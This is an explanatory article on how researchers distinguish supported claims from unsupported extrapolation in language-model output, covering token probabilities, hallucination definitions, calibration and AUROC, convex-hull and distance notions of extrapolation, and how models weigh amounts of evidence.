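# Telling supported claims from unsupported extrapolation in what language models assert

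## How language models produce claims and how signals of support are scored

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting how a passage will continue. Products such as ChatGPT and Claude use these models to answer questions. The answers are written in the same even, well-formed prose whether the model has ample evidence for them or none, so researchers have looked for other signals, inside the model or in a system built around it, that would distinguish supported answers from unsupported ones.

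The unit of study is the claim, a single statement in a model's output that a person could check on its own. A claim has support when the evidence available to the system makes it likely, either because the evidence states it or because it can be reliably derived from the evidence. A supported claim can still be false, as when a model faithfully repeats a mistake from a good encyclopedia, and a blind guess may turn out to be right. A claim that goes beyond the range of the evidence is called an extrapolation, though researchers define that word in several competing ways. Some extrapolations have support.

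### From scores to sentences

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model computes a raw score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, which usually contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. It converts the scores into probabilities, and a procedure called a decoder picks one token. That token is added to the end of the text, and the process repeats.

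Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case in which a customer-service system has only four possible next tokens. The conversion from scores to probabilities is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)},$$

where $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how sharply the probabilities favor the top score.

| Next token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
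|---|---|---|---|---|
| look up the order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| ask for clarification | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| deny the request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

A decoder that always takes the top token would look up the order every time. A decoder that samples picks each token at random in proportion to its probability, so at temperature 1 it would look up the order on about 64 runs in 100 and do something else on the rest. Raising the temperature makes the decoder pick something other than the top option more often, but doesn't change which option ranks first. Each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next step, so one unlikely choice early in an answer can change everything after it. This is the main reason that the same question can yield different answers.

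A model's output usually still varies at temperature zero, even though this setting in practice means always taking the top token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports that an open-weight Qwen model produced 80 distinct texts when given the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 texts agreed for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The texts differed because servers process many users' requests together, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the machine adds numbers, which slightly changes the rounding. When the company used routines that fix the order, all 1,000 texts were identical.

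At that first split, only the wording changed, because Queens is part of New York City. Anyone who treats variation between answers as a sign of guesswork therefore has to compare what the answers mean rather than their exact words.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*). Ten tokens at 0.9 each give about 0.35. A longer phrasing of a fact therefore tends to get a lower probability than a shorter one, so researchers often adjust for length. Even after this adjustment, the score applies to a particular wording rather than to the claim it expresses.

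Outsiders often cannot see these numbers. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting and not to request token probabilities when the model's reasoning is on, and GPT-6 Astra's reasoning cannot be turned off. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells developers to omit the temperature setting. An outsider can still ask Astra the same question ten times and compare the replies, but methods that need token probabilities work only inside the lab or on models that expose them.

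### Stored and supplied knowledge

Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it computes its scores, and the weights hold whatever the model retains from its training text. The survey *Beyond the Parameters* (2026) distinguishes this stored knowledge from information that the user puts in the prompt and from retrieved documents, which a search component finds and inserts when the question comes in. Stored knowledge becomes outdated as the world changes, and retrieval is partly a remedy for this.

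More importantly for judging support, a person can compare a claim with a retrieved document but cannot search a model's weights for the passage that a date came from. Researchers have methods for tracing an output to influential training examples, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider these less mature than the tools for measuring confidence.

Even when the prompt contains a relevant document, a model's answer may not come from it. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, notes that models often ignore supplied text that conflicts with what they learned in training. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports experiments with deliberately created conflicts, in which rephrasing the question or adding irrelevant prose could substantially change how much a model relied on memory. Training after the initial stage also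 shifted the balance between memory and the supplied text, but inconsistently across model families.

### Fluency and hallucination

Suppose two people ask a model when a bridge opened. One asks about the railway bridge over the Firth of Forth in Scotland and gets this:

> The Forth Bridge opened on 4 March 1890, after eight years of construction.

The other asks about a footbridge in a small town and gets this:

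> The Tannery Footbridge opened on 12 June 1908, after two years of construction.

Many books and web pages support the first answer. The second answer and the footbridge in it were made up for this example. Yet both answers have the same grammar and give a date precise to the day. In ordinary writing a date follows the words "opened on", so a model trained on such writing gives dates a high score there. It learns to produce the form of the sentence long before it has the right date, and can do so even if it never has it.

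Fluency cannot distinguish good answers from bad ones when a model writes every sentence well. In *Confabulations from ACL Publications (CAP)* (2025), a dataset of model answers about computational linguistics papers, annotators labelled fluency and factual accuracy separately. The models struggled mainly with factual accuracy in English, Spanish, French, Hindi and Bengali, and mainly with fluency in Gujarati and Telugu. Malayalam answers were spread fairly evenly across the four combinations of fluent or not and accurate or not. Human readers still rely on fluency. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) got worse at recognizing errors as the answers became more fluent and plausible.

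The footbridge answer is usually called a "hallucination", but the term is used loosely. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace it from machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence, to summarization, where it covers anything the source document does not support, even if true. Later writers used it for any fluent statement that is factually wrong. In their example, a prompt contains the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and then asks where Holmes lives. A model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call that reply a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while a researcher who works on general question answering might call it correct.

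Liu and colleagues propose a single definition, on which a model hallucinates when its output conflicts with an explicitly specified reference for what is true. This would force each test to declare its reference, but it would not make the errors alike. OATML, a machine-learning group at Oxford, complains in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that the term has grown to cover "almost every kind of being wrong", and sees no reason to expect one mechanism behind all these errors. The group studies only answers that change when the same question is asked again, which it calls "confabulations", a disputed term. A detector built for one kind of error may be useless against another, so a claim that a method "detects hallucinations" should specify which kind.

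### Where a signal can come from

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list several forms that a model's confidence can take: token probabilities, stated confidence (as when a model writes that it is 80% sure), and behavior such as hedging or declining to answer. A model can have accurate token probabilities but badly inflated stated confidence, or the reverse. Researchers also compare repeated answers with each other and check answers against documents.

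An entailment classifier is a model trained to estimate whether one text, if true, makes another true. It can be used to estimate whether a retrieved page supports a claim. OATML also uses one to compare pairs of answers, counting two answers as the same in meaning if each entails the other. These judgments can be wrong when context matters. For example, OATML's system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as equivalent answers to a question about what encephalitis inflames.

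A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes to produce each token. They collect activations from many answers already marked right or wrong and train the probe to predict the marks. If it succeeds on new answers, the activations contain information that correlates with correctness, though the model may not use that information when writing.

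### Calibration and ranking

Whatever its origin, a signal ends up as a number attached to an answer, and researchers ask two separate things of that number.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a 70% probability of being correct, about 70% of them are. Suppose a model gives 90% to ten answers and 60% to another ten, and six answers in each group are correct. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 30 percentage points in the first group and matches it in the second. The average gap, weighted by group size, is 15 points, or 0.15. This average is the expected calibration error, which Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, describe as the most common measure of calibration in deep learning. They note that when modern networks are miscalibrated, they are usually overconfident.

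AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures ranking. Take one correct answer and one wrong answer at random. AUROC is the chance that the correct one has the higher confidence or, equivalently, that a detector scores the wrong one as more suspect. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) gives the version that counts ties as half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \mathbb{P}(C^{+} > C^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{P}(C^{+} = C^{-}),$$

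with $C^{+}$ the confidence of the correct answer and $C^{-}$ that of the wrong one. Say three correct answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.6. That makes six pairs. The correct answer comes out ahead in four, ties in one and loses in one, so AUROC is 4.5 / 6 = 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A signal can do well on calibration and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe a model that attaches 0.7 to every answer and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it gives correct and wrong answers the same score, so it can't help pick out the errors. A detector that gives 0.99 to each of five correct answers and 0.95 to each of five wrong ones has a perfect AUROC of 1, but it is poorly calibrated because it assigns 95% confidence to answers that are all wrong.

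Real detectors show milder versions of both. In *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, the best-calibrated method had an expected calibration error of 0.083 after its scores were corrected, but its AUROC was 0.527, barely better than chance. The method with the second-highest AUROC, 0.638, was poorly calibrated. A detector based on entailment put 74% of its scores between 0.9 and 1.0 whether or not the answer was a hallucination.

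Studies of these signals often report AUROC alone, for a decent reason. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that stated confidence is often on the wrong scale, and that agreement among a handful of repeated answers can take only a handful of values, so neither is a good probability as it stands. A bad scale is also easier to fix than a bad ranking. Yang and colleagues list methods that refit confidence values after training, for instance by replacing each value with the share of correct answers among those with similar confidence. This requires marked answers to questions like the ones the system will meet. Stretching or shifting the scale can't fix a bad ranking, because it doesn't change the order.

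AUROC does not account for how common errors are. A yes-or-no detector that flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones has a respectable AUROC of 0.8. If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, it flags 40 of them along with 190 right answers, so only about one in six flagged answers is wrong.

Developers rarely publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found none, though they say they may have missed isolated cases. They add that ordinary users see only the generated text, not the probabilities behind it. Someone reading about the Tannery Footbridge therefore depends on the model, or a system around it, having a usable signal of support that separates the 1908 date from the 1890 one. That signal must also reach the reader, through words, labels, highlights or citations, in a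 form that changes what the reader believes.

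## What interpolation and extrapolation mean for a claim

Researchers use both "interpolation" and "extrapolation" for fabricated output. The invented opening date of the Tannery Footbridge looks like an interpolation, a value filled in between known ones, because it falls well within the range of the thousands of real opening dates in a model's training text. It also looks like an extrapolation, a value beyond the known ones, because nobody ever recorded an opening date for that bridge.

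Cao (2025), in *How Large Language Models (LLMs) Extrapolate*, writes that "artificial hallucination has another name: extrapolation". Cao's main example is a chatbot that answers a request for a reference with a likely title, a likely author, a plausible journal and a fake identifier. The survey *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) also lists extrapolation beyond the training data as a cause of error, such as when a model states an exact population for Atlantis. Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, use the opposite term, "mode interpolation", for what happens when an image generator blends neighboring clusters of training pictures into something that matches neither, such as a hand with six fingers. They call this interpolation even though the resulting pictures lie outside the training distribution.

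Interpolation and extrapolation had clear meanings in Andrey Kolmogorov and Norbert Wiener's work on time series around 1940. If we have temperature readings from ten and eleven o'clock, estimating the temperature at half past ten is interpolation, and forecasting it for noon is extrapolation. A claim about a footbridge doesn't obviously fall between or beyond known points in this way. Researchers have applied the distinction to models in three main ways, based on the shape of the training data, the distance from that data, or the evidence for the claim.

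### The convex hull

The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region without dents that contains them all. For pins on a board, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. In general, a new point $x$ lies in the hull of $x_1, \dots, x_N$ if it is a weighted average of them:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i x_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i = 1.$$

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) counts a new example as interpolation if it lies in the convex hull of the training data, and as extrapolation otherwise. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) had already used this definition, after a search of the machine-learning literature turned up no existing one.

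To apply the definition, researchers have to turn each example into a point. A 28-by-28 grayscale picture becomes a point with 784 coordinates, one per pixel. Balestriero and colleagues argue that once the number of coordinates passes about 100, new examples almost never fall in the hull. They start from a 1988 theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points drawn uniformly from a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, the chance that a new point lies in the hull of $N$ earlier ones goes to 1 if $N > 2^{d/2}/d$ and to 0 if $N$ is smaller. At $d = 100$, the threshold is about 11 trillion points.

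This happens because a high-dimensional ball has nearly all of its volume close to the surface. The outermost 5% of the radius holds about 10% of a flat disc's area but 99.4% of a 100-dimensional ball's volume. A new point therefore almost always lands near the surface, outside the flat faces that join the training points.

Real pictures don't fill a ball evenly, so Balestriero and colleagues also tested three standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR and ImageNet. They measured the share of test pictures that fell in the hull of the training pictures. The share dropped exponentially as they used more of each picture, and was negligible long before they used the full picture.

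They also addressed two objections. The first is that natural images occupy only a thin sheet within the space of all possible pictures. To test this, they generated data along a one-dimensional curve that bends through many dimensions. The amount of data needed to stay in the hull still grew exponentially with the number of dimensions the curve bends through, even though the curve itself has only one. The second is that interpolation might happen in the network's internal representation rather than among the pixels. To test that, they randomly picked 10, 20 or 30 of the 512 activations of a trained image network and counted again.

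| Test pictures inside the hull | 10 activations | 20 activations | 30 activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Balestriero and colleagues conclude that extrapolation is no sign of poor performance, because networks that outperform people were extrapolating all the time by this measure. Their experiments used only images, but the geometry applies to any data with enough coordinates. A prompt will almost certainly fall outside the hull unless it copies a training text exactly. Questions about the Forth Bridge and the Tannery Footbridge would both count as extrapolation, so we can't use the hull to tell the good date from the bad one.

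Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the geometry but thinks it was applied in the wrong space. For example, two neurons might respond to a stimulus on a line, each most strongly at its own preferred position. If the training set has two stimuli and every test stimulus lies between them, all the test stimuli are inside the hull on that line. Plotting one neuron's response against the other's turns the segment between the training stimuli into an arc. The hull of the two training points is then the straight chord joining the ends of the arc, and every test point lies outside it.

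Bonnasse-Gahot recovered the underlying "line" of a real network using an autoencoder, a second network that compresses data into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. The data were the 128 activations in the last hidden layer of small networks that classify pictures of digits and everyday objects. If the original network classifies just as well from the reconstructed activations, the compression has kept the information it needs. Eight numbers were enough, and sometimes four. In these smaller spaces, nearly all the test pictures fell inside the hull of the training pictures, and the more accurate networks needed fewer dimensions.

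This reply shows that whether a picture counts as interpolation or extrapolation depends on a choice the researcher makes. With a bottleneck of 16 numbers, only about half the test pictures were in the hull. Many of the pictures had gone from interpolation to extrapolation, although the network, the pictures and the labels had not changed.

The 16-number space did allow a useful comparison, because it had plenty of test pictures both inside and outside the hull. Bonnasse-Gahot found that a picture's distance to its nearest training example predicted correct classification much better than hull membership did. A picture inside the hull but far from any example was at risk of being misclassified, while one just outside but close to an example was usually classified correctly. This pattern did not hold on some distance measures for one group of networks, which performed poorly anyway.

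### Distance and disagreement

A definition based on distance can also apply to text. A prefix is the text that comes before the token a model is predicting. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (Cen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses $\mathcal{X}$ for the set of prefixes in the training data. Statisticians call this set the "training support", a sense of "support" unrelated to evidence for a claim. The distance $d(X', \mathcal{X})$ from a new prefix $X'$ to this set could be, for example, the number of tokens that must change to reach the nearest training prefix.

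They then consider all the models of a given kind that make identical predictions on every training prefix. Such models can still disagree elsewhere. Their "extrapolation uncertainty" is the largest disagreement between any two of them on any prefix within distance $\delta$ of the training data:

$$\mathcal{U}(\delta) = \sup_{X' :\, d(X', \mathcal{X}) \le \delta} \;\; \sup_{P,\, P' \text{ agree on } \mathcal{X}} \mathrm{TV}\big(P(\cdot \mid X'),\, P'(\cdot \mid X')\big).$$

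Total variation (TV) is the largest gap between the probabilities that two models give to the same set of next tokens. If one model gives "1890" a probability of 0.7 and "1908" 0.3, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the total variation is 0.5.

I like to think of this as a measure of what the data leave open.

 It is zero for any prefix in the training data, and it can only stay level or grow as the distance increases.

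The definition describes the worst case within reach across a whole family of models, so it doesn't score individual claims. It also measures agreement between models rather than truth, so a falsehood that the training data repeat word for word gets zero uncertainty. Cen and colleagues propose altering each prefix slightly at random before every prediction, for instance by inserting synonyms, and prove that a suitable alteration reduces the uncertainty to zero. But their condition would also hold for an alteration that replaced every prompt with the same training sentence. The models would then agree perfectly, and each would answer every question as though the question were that sentence.

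Distance alone can also mislead. "The Tannery Bridge opened on" differs by one word from "The Forth Bridge opened on", but that similarity is no evidence of when the Tannery Bridge opened. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) describes a similar effect in embedding space, where a program represents texts as points and puts similar texts near each other. One fabricated answer about Roth IRAs, an American type of retirement account, invented a flat 15% withdrawal tax and compulsory payouts from age 65. It used only ordinary financial vocabulary, so it landed close to the correct answer. Fabrications that borrowed terms from a neighboring field landed further away and were easier to detect. Detectors that measure distance can therefore catch some fabrications, but they can miss false claims that use the right vocabulary.

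Distance, like the hull, depends on the space in which it is measured. In *Arithmetic with Language Models*, Maltoni and Ferrara (2023) trained a tiny language model, with about 701,000 adjustable numbers, to add and multiply binary numbers from 0 to 127. They kept 4,096 of the 16,384 possible pairs out of training. When they chose those pairs at random, the model added all of them correctly. It also added all of them correctly when they held out a block of pairs whose strings of zeros and ones were similar. But when they held out a block of pairs that were close in value, every pair in which both numbers were between 32 and 95, accuracy on addition fell to 93.7%.

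Numbers that are close in value can have very different binary strings. In seven binary digits, 63 is 0111111 and 64 is 1000000, which differ in every digit. The result suggests that the model was working with values, and that a gap in those values hurt its performance. By the convex-hull definition, every sum in the missing block was interpolation, because the block is in the middle of the range with training pairs all around it. Maltoni and Ferrara, however, treat the gap as a test of extrapolation.

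### Context-directed extrapolation

Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, use "extrapolation" for nearly everything a language model does, right or wrong. On their account, training gives a model a large stock of expectations, and the prompt determines which of them it extrapolates from, a process they call "context-directed extrapolation". Their example is the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", which a model completes with 12. The most common continuation of "8 + 3 =" in ordinary text is surely 11, so the model can't just be repeating the most likely phrase. The two worked examples have steered it to add the numbers and then add one.

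Those examples don't settle the rule by themselves. "Multiply the second number by 5/3" also gives 5 and 20, and for the last sum it would give 5. Someone who prefers 12 relies on background knowledge about which rules people tend to use. On this account, the model's training serves the same purpose.

Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues describe hallucination as the same process gone wrong, either because the prompt fails to bring up the relevant training data or because no such data exist. This description is plausible, but readers can't use it to test a claim. They say that a hallucination occurs when extrapolation leads outside the correct range, so a reader would already have to know that range to identify one.

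Their conclusions about the limits of models have also held up poorly. They cited a test in which GPT-4 solved 35.6% of simple block-stacking problems, but none when unrelated words replaced terms such as "blue block". From this and similar results they inferred that models couldn't apply a general idea to a really new set of items. In August, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on ten results from OpenAI on open mathematical problems, including two posed by Paul Erdős, with proofs certified by the proof checker Lean.

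### Support from the evidence as a whole

When a journal referee criticizes a conclusion as "an extrapolation", the referee usually means that the evidence doesn't support it, and isn't referring to hulls or distances. Under this evidential definition, a claim extrapolates if the available evidence, taken together, fails to make it likely.

Surveys of hallucination use a narrower version of this idea. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "extrinsic" hallucinations as text that the input can neither support nor refute, such as a claim that a "Parisian Tiger" was hunted to extinction in 1885. That category depends on a claim's relation to a supplied text, whereas the evidential definition covers all the evidence the system has, including its training data and the output of any tools.

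"Taken together" matters for two reasons. First, separate pieces of evidence can combine to support a claim that none of them contains. If one document says that a woman was born on the day the Forth Bridge opened, and another dates the opening to 4 March 1890, together they give her date of birth. Second, evidence can conflict, so a passage that states a claim outright is poor support for it if five better passages contradict it.

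This definition has no formula. Somebody has to decide how reliable a derivation must be and what evidence the system has, which is hard when much of that evidence went into the weights. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) offers a simpler criterion. It treats the training data as a set of facts and argues that a model is likely to hallucinate when a fact is missing from the set, even if a computer could work it out. That seems right for a birth date, because no rule connects a person's name to the day they were born, but wrong for a sum, because a few rules cover every case.

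It is clearer to use "interpolation" and "extrapolation" only for a claim's position relative to the data, and to treat support and truth as two separate matters. If extrapolation simply meant lack of support, a correct sum that nobody had ever written down would, oddly, count as interpolation.

### Five test claims

The following five claims fall in different places on these three scales. The schoolteacher, Agnes Thorley, is fictional.

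| Claim | Position relative to the data | Support | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Forth Bridge opened on 4 March 1890. | Inside, with many mentions | Strong | True |
| 481,937,205 + 269,058,116 = 750,995,321 | Outside, probably never written before | Complete, by derivation | True |
| Agnes Thorley was born on 9 May 1843. | Inside, with one mention | Thin, from a single source | True if the source is right |
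| The Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon. | Inside, with many mentions | Poor once all the evidence counts | False |
| The drug works. | Close in wording, partly outside in content | Partial, from one trial | Open |

The bridge claim is the easy case, where all three scales agree. A method that gets it wrong is useless, but getting it right is only weak evidence that a method works, because a method that only counted mentions would get it right too.

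The sum shows that a claim can fall outside the training data and still be supported. There are about 8 × 10<sup>17</sup> ordered pairs of nine-digit numbers, so hardly any of these sums can appear in a training set. Yet anyone who knows how to carry digits can check the answer, and a model with a calculator can get it without relying on memory. The Lean-certified proofs that SiliconANGLE described are also fully supported extrapolation, since every step follows from the premises even though the result is new. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

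Agnes Thorley's birthday is the reverse case. Suppose one transcribed parish register gives the date and no other page mentions her. The claim is at distance zero from the training data, but its accuracy depends on one clerk and one transcriber. The model may also not have retained the date. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes errors caused by missing or poorly learned facts from errors a model makes despite having the relevant information. The two can look alike in the model's output. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for a person's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered "03-07" (3 July or 7 March), then 15 June, then 1 January, all of which were wrong. *A comprehensive taxonomy* attributes such errors partly to models' inability to recognize the limits of their knowledge, though this is disputed.

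The Great Wall claim is as familiar as the claim about the bridge, so a method that favors familiar claims will tend to accept both. But pages that copy one another are not independent evidence, and most training sets will also contain corrections and the figures needed to work out the answer. A wall six meters wide, seen from 384,000 kilometers away, looks about as wide as a human hair seen from four kilometers. The evidence as a whole therefore goes against the claim. A system that had only the copies, with no corrections or measurements, might have reasonable support for something false.

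"The drug works" is the hardest claim to classify. Suppose that in one trial, patients who took the drug recovered faster than those who took a placebo. That is decent evidence that the drug worked for those patients, at that dose, over those weeks. The claim drops these limits, as overgeneralized summaries do, so it also covers patients whom nobody studied. Its wording may still be nearly identical to a sentence in the trial report, so a measure of textual distance would place it very close to its source. And if four other trials found no effect, a system that retrieved only the successful one would find apparent support for a claim that the evidence as a whole did not support.

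## Confidence and the amount of evidence behind it

A single trial or parish register can justify a fairly high probability, which one more document can then lower. The probability alone doesn't show how easily this could happen, because it measures how likely a claim is given the available evidence, not how much evidence there is.

A coin whose chance of heads nobody knows makes the point in numbers. Suppose that before the first toss every chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely, an assumption that statisticians call a uniform prior. After $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, the probability that the next toss lands heads is

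$$p = \frac{k+1}{n+2}.$$

One head in two tosses gives an estimate of 2/4, and twenty heads in forty gives 21/42, so both estimates are 0.5. If the next toss lands heads, the first estimate rises to 3/5, or 0.60, but the second rises only to 22/43, or about 0.51. After two tosses, there is a 95% chance that the coin's true rate of heads is between about 9% and 91%. After forty, the range narrows to about 35% to 65%.

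John Maynard Keynes, in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), called the amount of evidence behind a probability the "weight" of the argument. New evidence can raise or lower the probability, but on Keynes's account it always adds weight.

In *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992), the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky found that people give too little regard to the weight of evidence (how much of it there is) and base their confidence more on its strength (how extreme it is). Suppose a coin favors one side three times in five, but nobody knows which side. Five heads in five spins and 19 heads in 33 spins are equally good evidence that it favors heads. The probability is about 0.88 in both cases, because heads lead by five in each. Someone who looks mainly at the proportion of heads will feel much surer after the five straight heads.

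### How firmly a model holds a prediction

*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) splits what it calls a model's belief into content and weight. The content is the prediction the model gives now, and the weight is the number of new observations that prediction is worth. The paper tests whether language models keep track of weight. A single answer can't reveal the weight, so the paper measures how far the answer moves when the model receives more evidence.

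Their prompts describe a coin and then give evidence about it. A "record" lists up to 64 tosses as a string of H's and T's, and a "summary" states only the counts. Other prompts report a rate from a source of known reliability or tell the model to assume one. The model then estimates either the number of heads in the next 100 tosses or the probability that the next toss is heads. The researchers also ran each prompt with sixteen new tosses added, of which 25% or 75% were heads, and fitted the estimates to

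$$p_{\text{after}} = c + a\pi + S\kappa,$$

where $\pi$ is the share of heads in the old evidence and $\kappa$ the share in the new. The slope $a$ shows how much the old evidence still counts, and $S$ how much the new evidence counts. With $m$ new tosses, the weight is $w = m\,a/S$. For an ideal observer with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, $a$ is 64/82 and $S$ is 16/82, so $w$ is 64. The old evidence is worth exactly as many tosses as it contains.

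They tested nine open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 8 billion to 397 billion parameters. These are the weights for five of them when the evidence was 64 tosses:

| Model | Record, next 100 tosses | Summary, next 100 tosses | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
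| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

A record and its summary carry the same information about the coin, and both questions are about the same quantity, so every value in every row should be 64. The nine models treated 64 tosses as if they were 20 to 53 tosses when given the record, and 9 to 151 when given the summary. The largest model came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

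The title refers to a simpler comparison. The researchers paired a prompt containing a record of 64 tosses with one containing a summary, choosing pairs for which a model's estimates agreed to within 0.02, and then added the same 16 tosses to both. In four of the six models they ran on their own machines, the estimate from the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the estimate from the record. In Qwen3.8-27B, the estimate from the record moved 2.5 times as far as the one from the summary. In Qwen3-32B, the two estimates moved about equally far.

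Li and colleagues propose that these models carry an answer forward without the evidence behind it, and work out how much evidence there was each time from whatever text they can reread. An experiment with steering, which means adding numbers to a model's activations to push its output in a chosen direction, fits this account. In the two 8-billion-parameter models, steering could produce the same prediction as a real record. After sixteen new tosses, at most 12% of the effect survived in one model and 24% in the other, compared with 42% and 43% for real records. A passage of the same length about a town library left the effect in place, so the loss came from the new evidence. The result did not hold in Qwen3.8-27B, which kept its steered prediction at least as well as a natural one.

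Written reasoning largely fixed the problem. When three of the models reasoned before answering, they gave 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 tosses in either form. They wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and computed a proportion from the total. When they miscounted, their answer usually matched the miscount. This reasoning took a median of 1,926 to 11,149 tokens per record, depending on the model.

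Three proprietary models did better than most of the open ones. Gemini 4 Argon gave the evidence a weight of 58 to 64 in both forms, and Claude Opus 5.5 gave it 66 in both, though Claude's reasoning can't be switched off and may account for the result. GPT-6 Sol gave the evidence a weight of 67 to 72 when it was presented as a record, but only 39 to 49 when it was presented as a summary. The finding that models pick up the content of evidence but not its weight therefore applies mainly to open models that answer directly.

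Li and colleagues also tested only coins, with the evidence still in the prompt. They did not test facts that a model learned in training, where there is no text to reread. If their account extends to such facts, a model could give Agnes Thorley's birthday correctly but have no record of whether the date came from one page or a thousand. That is a guess, but it would explain why stored knowledge is so hard to grade by the amount of evidence behind it.

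Evidence also varies in quality, which coin tosses can't capture. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o questions with several kinds of evidence and asked them to state their confidence in their answers. Good evidence raised GPT-4o's average confidence on science questions from 0.925 to 0.986, while evidence from other questions, which should have had no effect, lowered it to 0.861. On arithmetic problems, misleading evidence raised GPT-3.5-turbo's confidence from 0.74 to 0.93 while its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%. Any text that looked like a worked solution seems to have counted in favor of the answer. Both models are old now, so the exact figures matter less than the kind of error.

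### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

A probability of 0.5 can come from having little evidence or from knowing that a coin is fair. Yang and colleagues use the fair coin to illustrate aleatoric uncertainty, which is inherent in the matter and remains even with more information. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, so more evidence can reduce it.

Uncertainty is harder to classify as aleatoric or epistemic when questions are in ordinary language. "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" has three right answers: heat, fuel and oxygen. A model that gives each of them a third of the time varies a lot but is never wrong. Agnes Thorley has only one birthday, but a model that never learned it might spread its answers across the calendar. The same spread from rolling a 366-sided die would be aleatoric, but here it is epistemic, because checking the parish register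 would resolve it. If the register had burned and no copy survived, the uncertainty would still be epistemic, even though nobody could reduce it in practice.

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, make the distinction exact. Let $p^*$ be the true distribution of answers to a question and $p$ the model's distribution. Then

$$\underbrace{-\sum_y p^*(y)\log p(y)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{H(p^*)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

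The entropy $H(p^*)$ measures how widely the true answers spread. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one. For the fire triangle, estimating $p^*$ from how often each answer occurs with the question's subject in a body of text gives 35% heat, 36% fuel and 29% oxygen. A model that matches those shares has aleatoric uncertainty of about 1.1 and no epistemic uncertainty. A model that spreads Thorley's birthday evenly over 366 dates has no aleatoric uncertainty and epistemic uncertainty of log 366, or about 5.9.

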